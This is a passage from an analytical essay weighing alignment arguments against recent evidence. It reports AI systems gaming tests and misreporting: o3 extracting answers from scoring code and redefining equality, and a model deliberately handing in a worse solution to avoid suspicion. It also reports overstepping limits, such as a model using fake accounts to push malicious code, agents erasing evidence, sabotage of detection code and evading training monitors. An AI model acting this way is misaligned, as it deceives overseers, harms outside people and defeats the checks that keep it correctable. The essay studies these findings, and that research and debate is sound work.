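Here d measures how strongly the search has optimized, and α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the true gain is greatest at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. By d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, the true gain has fallen back to zero, but the small reward model's score keeps rising because the search has found answers that exploit that model's mistakes.

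This is the pattern MIRI warned about, in a system that learned its values from examples. But with larger reward models, and ones trained on more comparisons, optimisation could go further before the true gain declined. Developers can also stop early or penalise answers that differ too much from what the original model would have written, a crude version of Soares's wish that the broom would "not try too hard". The drawback is that people want a superintelligence largely for plans nobody would otherwise have thought of, and those differ greatly from anything the original model would write.

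The question of extreme optimisation therefore remains open, though the small experiments support MIRI's view. Barnett's view would gain support if the safe range kept widening faster than the machines' ability to search it, so that stronger models trained on the same written principles kept finding plans that people approved of after close examination. So far, researchers have mostly been able to measure this where another model replaces the human judges.

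## Whether a machine that understands our intentions acts on them

Language models can usually work out what people mean, but they could still do something else. In 2014 Loosemore argued that a highly capable machine wouldn't, because it would take its makers' objections as a reason to correct itself. In 2025 METR questioned a language model that it had caught cheating.

### What o3 answered

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, behaved on a set of programming and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and METR's scoring code timed the program and compared its output with the correct answer. o3's program found the correct answer by searching the scoring code while it was running, and returned that answer instead of calculating it. The program also switched off a setting that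 the scorer needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to take almost no time. In another task, o3 redefined what "equal" meant so that the scorer treated every answer as equal to the right one.

METR showed o3 one of o3's own cheating plans and asked ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. The answer was "no" every time. This differs from older examples of reward hacking, in which a program exploited a badly scored video game with no understanding of what its designers wanted. But on some other tasks o3 reliably said that its actions were what the user wanted, so part of what METR counted as cheating may have been misunderstanding.

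The ten answers also came after o3 had made its plan. They show that it could recognise cheating when somebody asked, and it might not have considered the matter beforehand. A second experiment deals with this better. METR took a task on which o3 often cheated, added one of four instructions to the prompt, and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. (With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent, and METR admitted that o3 may have noticed that the story was contrived.)

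How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the test. It cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, and in about 30 per cent on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task it eventually cheated in every run. METR thought the most likely explanation was that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to get round. This looks like a small example of Yudkowsky's old forecast that a machine with a flawed goal behaves well until it finds another way to score. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and METR ran them with different software, so access to the scoring function may not explain the whole difference.

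People who took the same tests were paid for high scores, and METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

METR suspected that o3 had picked up the habit in training. METR's tests are probably more like the exercises where developers reward high scores than the ones where they reward following instructions. If so, o3 knew what users wanted, but that knowledge had little influence on what it did when it could raise a score.

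Bensinger said in 2013 that a machine could know what its makers meant and not do it, and he has been proved right. The problem has so far persisted in models more capable than o3, which Loosemore might have said was nowhere near the superintelligence he was writing about. On one of its standard set-ups, METR recorded a higher cheating rate in 2026 for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model. An early Claude Mythos model got hold of the answers to a test, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

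### How often models cheat

A machine can act against our wishes so rarely that it hardly matters. Even with o3, METR detected no cheating in more than 99 per cent of runs on HCAST. METR also saw cheating in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's earlier o1, but its impression was that o3 cheated substantially more often than previous models, so the rate probably differs a good deal between models. Developers have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, because it makes a model less useful to customers. But models from several companies were still cheating, which METR took as a sign that the problem may not be easy to solve.

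A low rate in a few thousand test runs doesn't rule out rare disasters either. If testers run n independent trials and see no serious incident, they can be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is below about

3 / n

so 3,000 clean runs put it below one in a thousand. A model that does ten million tasks a day could then still cause up to ten thousand incidents a day. Most would be trivial, but it takes a very large number of tests to say anything about the worst ones.

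Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Claude had some excuse, because the testers had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access and had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic used Claude and simpler filters to search about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. An earlier, much smaller search had missed one of the four, so the larger search may also have missed something.

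The incident at Britain's AISI is harder to excuse. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have noticed they were being tested.

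That second possibility affects every number in this area, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will get excellent scores. Detection is also imperfect. NIST, the US standards institute, searched its own records for agents that had cheated, and warned that its counts reflect what its tool detected and aren't an absolute claim about how any model behaves.

Some agents also hide their misbehaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent both went too far and used some form of deception. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored instructions to use a particular piece of software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. That is difficult to read as a misunderstanding, though a list of incidents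 can't be used to estimate how common they are.

### Learning to please the grader

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. These two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart.

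To change what the model believed, the researchers had another model write thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, training manuals and company memos, in which the grader wants one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They did not simply write "the grader prefers X" in the prompt, because a capable model may take this for a test and respond with whatever it thinks the testers hope to see. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same task. A model that acts on its developers' wishes should follow the leadership in both cases, while one that seeks a high score should follow the grader.

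It matters that the documents describe both preferences. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared it. A model that had read only that the grader likes a certain style of code might use that style because it assumed users like it too.

Before relying on the method, the researchers tried it on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run aimed purely at capability. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and can finish its task only by breaking that promise.

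| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The last column is the ratio of the two rates' odds, where a rate p has odds p / (1 − p). For the late version, this is (0.87 / 0.13) / (0.09 / 0.91), or about 68. The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted would score well, and this choice was often explicit in its written reasoning.

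The same tendency appeared in morally trivial choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model followed the grader more as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

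Loosemore was right that an intelligent machine would adjust its behaviour when it learned that somebody disapproved. The late version of o3 went from breaking its promise nearly every time to keeping it nearly every time. But it adjusted to satisfy the grader, even where that conflicted with what the developers wanted.

These results may not generalise far, for several reasons. These versions of o3 had no safety training, and OpenAI never released them. The fake documents mention honesty often, which may have changed the models' behaviour regardless of whose preferences the documents described. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo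 3 may have had less of this training than o3, or the effect may depend on details of how OpenAI trains its models. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does mean that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce models that try to please the grader.

Finished models show some traces of it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, although the prompts didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding activity in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, which suggests that thinking about the grader had helped it earn reward.

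### Why training might favour it

An equation from evolutionary biology helps to explain how such a habit could spread. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Applied to training, it gives

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and w is how strongly training reinforces the attempt. Suppose that 10 per cent of attempts cheat. The cheats succeed 90 per cent of the time and the honest attempts 50 per cent, and training makes each kind more common in proportion to its success. The covariance is 0.036 and the average success rate is 0.54, so cheating rises by 0.067, from 10 per cent to nearly 17. After four such rounds more than half of all attempts are cheats.

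Training can make a trait more common without rewarding the trait itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment with a very simple artificial learner in which the reward rule stayed the same and only the trait's correlation with success varied. Traits became more common when they were positively correlated with reward and rarer when they were negatively correlated. A habit of thinking about graders could spread in the same way if attempts that include such thoughts happen to score better.

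Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed this kind of reasoning into a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework breaks the change in a trait into the separate training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure those pressures instead of arguing about them. It predicts, among other things, that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

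If a model practises on 10,000 problems of a single kind, a trick that works only on that kind can earn reward 10,000 times. If the problems are split evenly among a hundred kinds, each trick can earn reward only 100 times. Working out what the grader is checking can help with all 10,000 in either case, so variety gives it an advantage over the tricks. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion in a toy model, and finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

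More varied training can favor reward-seeking because that strategy works on every task, which is a problem because developers normally hope variety will teach a model what they really want. Doing the task properly also works on every task, so if graders never made mistakes, both strategies would earn the same reward and this kind of selection would favor neither. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where graders make mistakes, so better graders should reduce that advantage. So far, these results are mostly about simple models, and nobody knows how large the advantage is in the training of a frontier model.

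### Habits that spread

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the model gave alarming answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, a model trained on them wrote the same sort of code but did not give alarming answers to the unrelated questions. The first model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code.

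MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found later that year that reward hacking can have the same effect. They taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming exercises where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it became more deceptive in unrelated tests. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the job 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises prevented most of the spread of misbehaviour to other tasks, although the model went on cheating in the exercises.

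These results fit Loosemore's picture of motivation surprisingly well. He expected a mind's goals to be spread throughout it rather than contained in a single statement. If a language model's values were stored separately from its programming habits, training on insecure code should not have changed those values. Yudkowsky's usual example of a machine with one compact goal gives no reason to expect that training on code would change a model's answers about slavery.

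But Loosemore found this picture reassuring because so many constraints would hardly ever all fail at once. That holds only if they fail independently, and in these experiments a few thousand bad examples in one narrow field weakened many of them together. The connections he expected to keep a machine's behaviour good can also spread a fault from one part of its behaviour to the rest.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the situations a model was trained on. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved its models' behaviour much more broadly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reported the same result for a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, which behaved better in fields outside its training and was more resistant to prompts urging it to play a bad character.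 The effect was much weaker in the other models tested, perhaps because their training data wasn't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve. Motivation that spreads this way is therefore not inherently safe or dangerous.

A machine's understanding of our intentions does make its faults harder to repair. An obvious remedy is to penalise cheating that a monitor detects during training, which is a little like the checking code Loosemore relied on. METR warned in 2025 that this also rewards cheating the monitor can't see, and OpenAI had already found models responding to such training by cheating more cleverly. Yudkowsky expected this pattern from patches, with the machine taking another route when one is blocked.

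A newer method does not penalize cheating. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from the cheating that a monitor detects, but confine what it learns to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models, this removed even some kinds of cheating that the monitor had missed, and the models still learned to do the task. If the method works on large models, developers could use the tendency of bad habits to occur together to remove cheating they had not detected.

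### Why the present risk is low

Anthropic is fairly calm about the danger. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". The evidence for this includes experience with earlier models and experiments with deliberately bad training. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

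METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Anthropic could have redacted the review but didn't. METR's agreement is some evidence that the risk was low, since METR has spent years collecting examples of models behaving badly and has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

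However, the reviewers' main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk rose. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

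Some invented numbers show why the reason matters. Suppose the risk is the chance that a model would try to do something catastrophic, times the chance that it could, times the chance that nobody stops it:

20% × 0.1% × 50% = 0.01%

The result is small because the middle number is small, and it would stay small even if the first number were much larger. If models became capable enough to raise the middle number to 50 per cent and nothing else changed, the risk would be 5 per cent. Because the low estimate depends on the models' limited ability, it is reassuring about 2026 but is poor evidence that their goals match ours.

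The middle number shows signs of rising. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge. According to Futurism, METR's researchers did not think this was a reason for alarm yet. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from July's models as low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

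### The dispute over falsifiability

Optimists and pessimists both say these results support their view, which raises the suspicion that no result would count against either. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that this is true of the case made in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett had earlier argued that GPT-4 largely solved the problem of describing human values. He, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will help to destroy the world.

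Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about what today's training methods produce should predict something about the models those methods have already produced. They aren't asking for a live example of a hostile superintelligence. They point out that millions of people use AI every day, in situations that never came up in its training, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this of anybody. A coworker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it isn't reasonable to believe that without specific evidence.

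The book does offer some evidence in an online appendix, including models that cheat at programming, flatter their users or threaten blackmail in tests. Yudkowsky and Soares regard these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues point out that cheating, flattery and blackmail are all very human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but it is less reassuring than they suggest. As one reader commented, a single human with vastly more power than everyone else would be dangerous too, even without alien preferences.

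Barnett and colleagues also dispute the comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue that you don't get what you train for. Natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so Barnett and colleagues expect a much closer match between training and result, as when a child raised to think that lending at interest is wrong grows up believing it. A commenter replied that developers can adjust every parameter without knowing how to set them. Developers choose a fairly simple measure of success and let the training procedure set the parameters. The evidence on reward hacking suggests that both are partly right. Models tend to learn what training rewards, but that isn't always what the developers intended.

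The pessimists deserve less credit for predicting reward hacking than some of them think. Another commenter traced the problem back to well before the arguments between Yudkowsky and Hibbard. In 1998 researchers taught a simulated cyclist to ride towards a goal by rewarding it for getting closer, but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles. A few years later a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to shuffle back and forth along one straight piece. Anyone who knew the field could have predicted that machines would exploit badly chosen rewards. MIRI's side added the prediction that machines would go on doing so after they understood what people wanted, and o3's behaviour confirmed it.

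The pessimists' main answer is that their forecast concerns machines much more capable than today's. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can kill us and a time after, and argue that methods tested in the first period have to work on the first try in the second. On this view, well-behaved chatbots aren't evidence against the pessimists, who expect weak machines to behave well, or at least not to succeed at anything terrible. Some pessimists add that their opponents' forecast can be just as hard to test early. A warning that a house fire will kill the dog can be tested early against a prediction that the fire will go out, but not against a prediction that it will grow and somehow spare the dog. Critics of this reply say that a theory can also be too vague to test whatever its rivals predict, as with "the sky may or may not be green", which can't turn out false.

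Probability theory sets a limit on how far either side can go with this. Yudkowsky explained the rule himself in 2007. If an observation would make you more confident, then failing to see it has to make you less confident, so that the average over both outcomes equals what you believe now. Suppose a pessimist gives a theory a 50 per cent chance and thinks it 60 per cent likely that next year's models will cheat more. If more cheating would raise the pessimist's confidence to 60 per cent, less cheating must lower it to 35, because

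0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35% = 50%

Pessimists who cite o3's cheating as confirmation have to become somewhat less confident when newer models behave better, and optimists who cite polite chatbots have to do the same because of the fake accounts that Mythos 5 used. Neither side does this very often. The pessimists may well be right that the strongest test is still to come, but then the reward-hacking results can't strongly support their view either.

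### What would change their minds

Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between AI that can't resist control and AI that can. They expect a long period in which AI can resist in some circumstances but not in others, much as Microsoft is too powerful to switch off like a tool but couldn't conquer the world. People would use this time to find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

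If such a period comes, it should test the pessimists' view. They ought to become less worried if, over several generations of models, agents that could have escaped or seized resources, and didn't know anyone was watching, kept choosing not to. It would also count against their view if cheating stayed rare as models became more capable, and if fixes for one kind of misbehaviour reduced others that developers hadn't trained against. Yudkowsky and Soares could still say that the real danger comes later, but they would have to explain why a tendency they expect to be fatal in a superintelligence showed no sign of growing as models approached that level.

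Barnett's side should worry more if each round of fixes made misbehaviour rarer but better hidden, or if a model that had done very well in tests did serious harm once it had a real opportunity. They should also worry if reward-seeking rose steadily throughout training in released models that had also had safety training, because that would suggest that better test scores partly reflect a model's growing skill at working out what testers want.

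Researchers could start on some of this now. Højmark and colleagues' method works on finished models, and because it plants beliefs in a model instead of stating them in a prompt, the model is less likely to recognise the test. Developers could run it on every new model before and after safety training and publish the results, even embarrassing ones. Both sides could predict the results beforehand.
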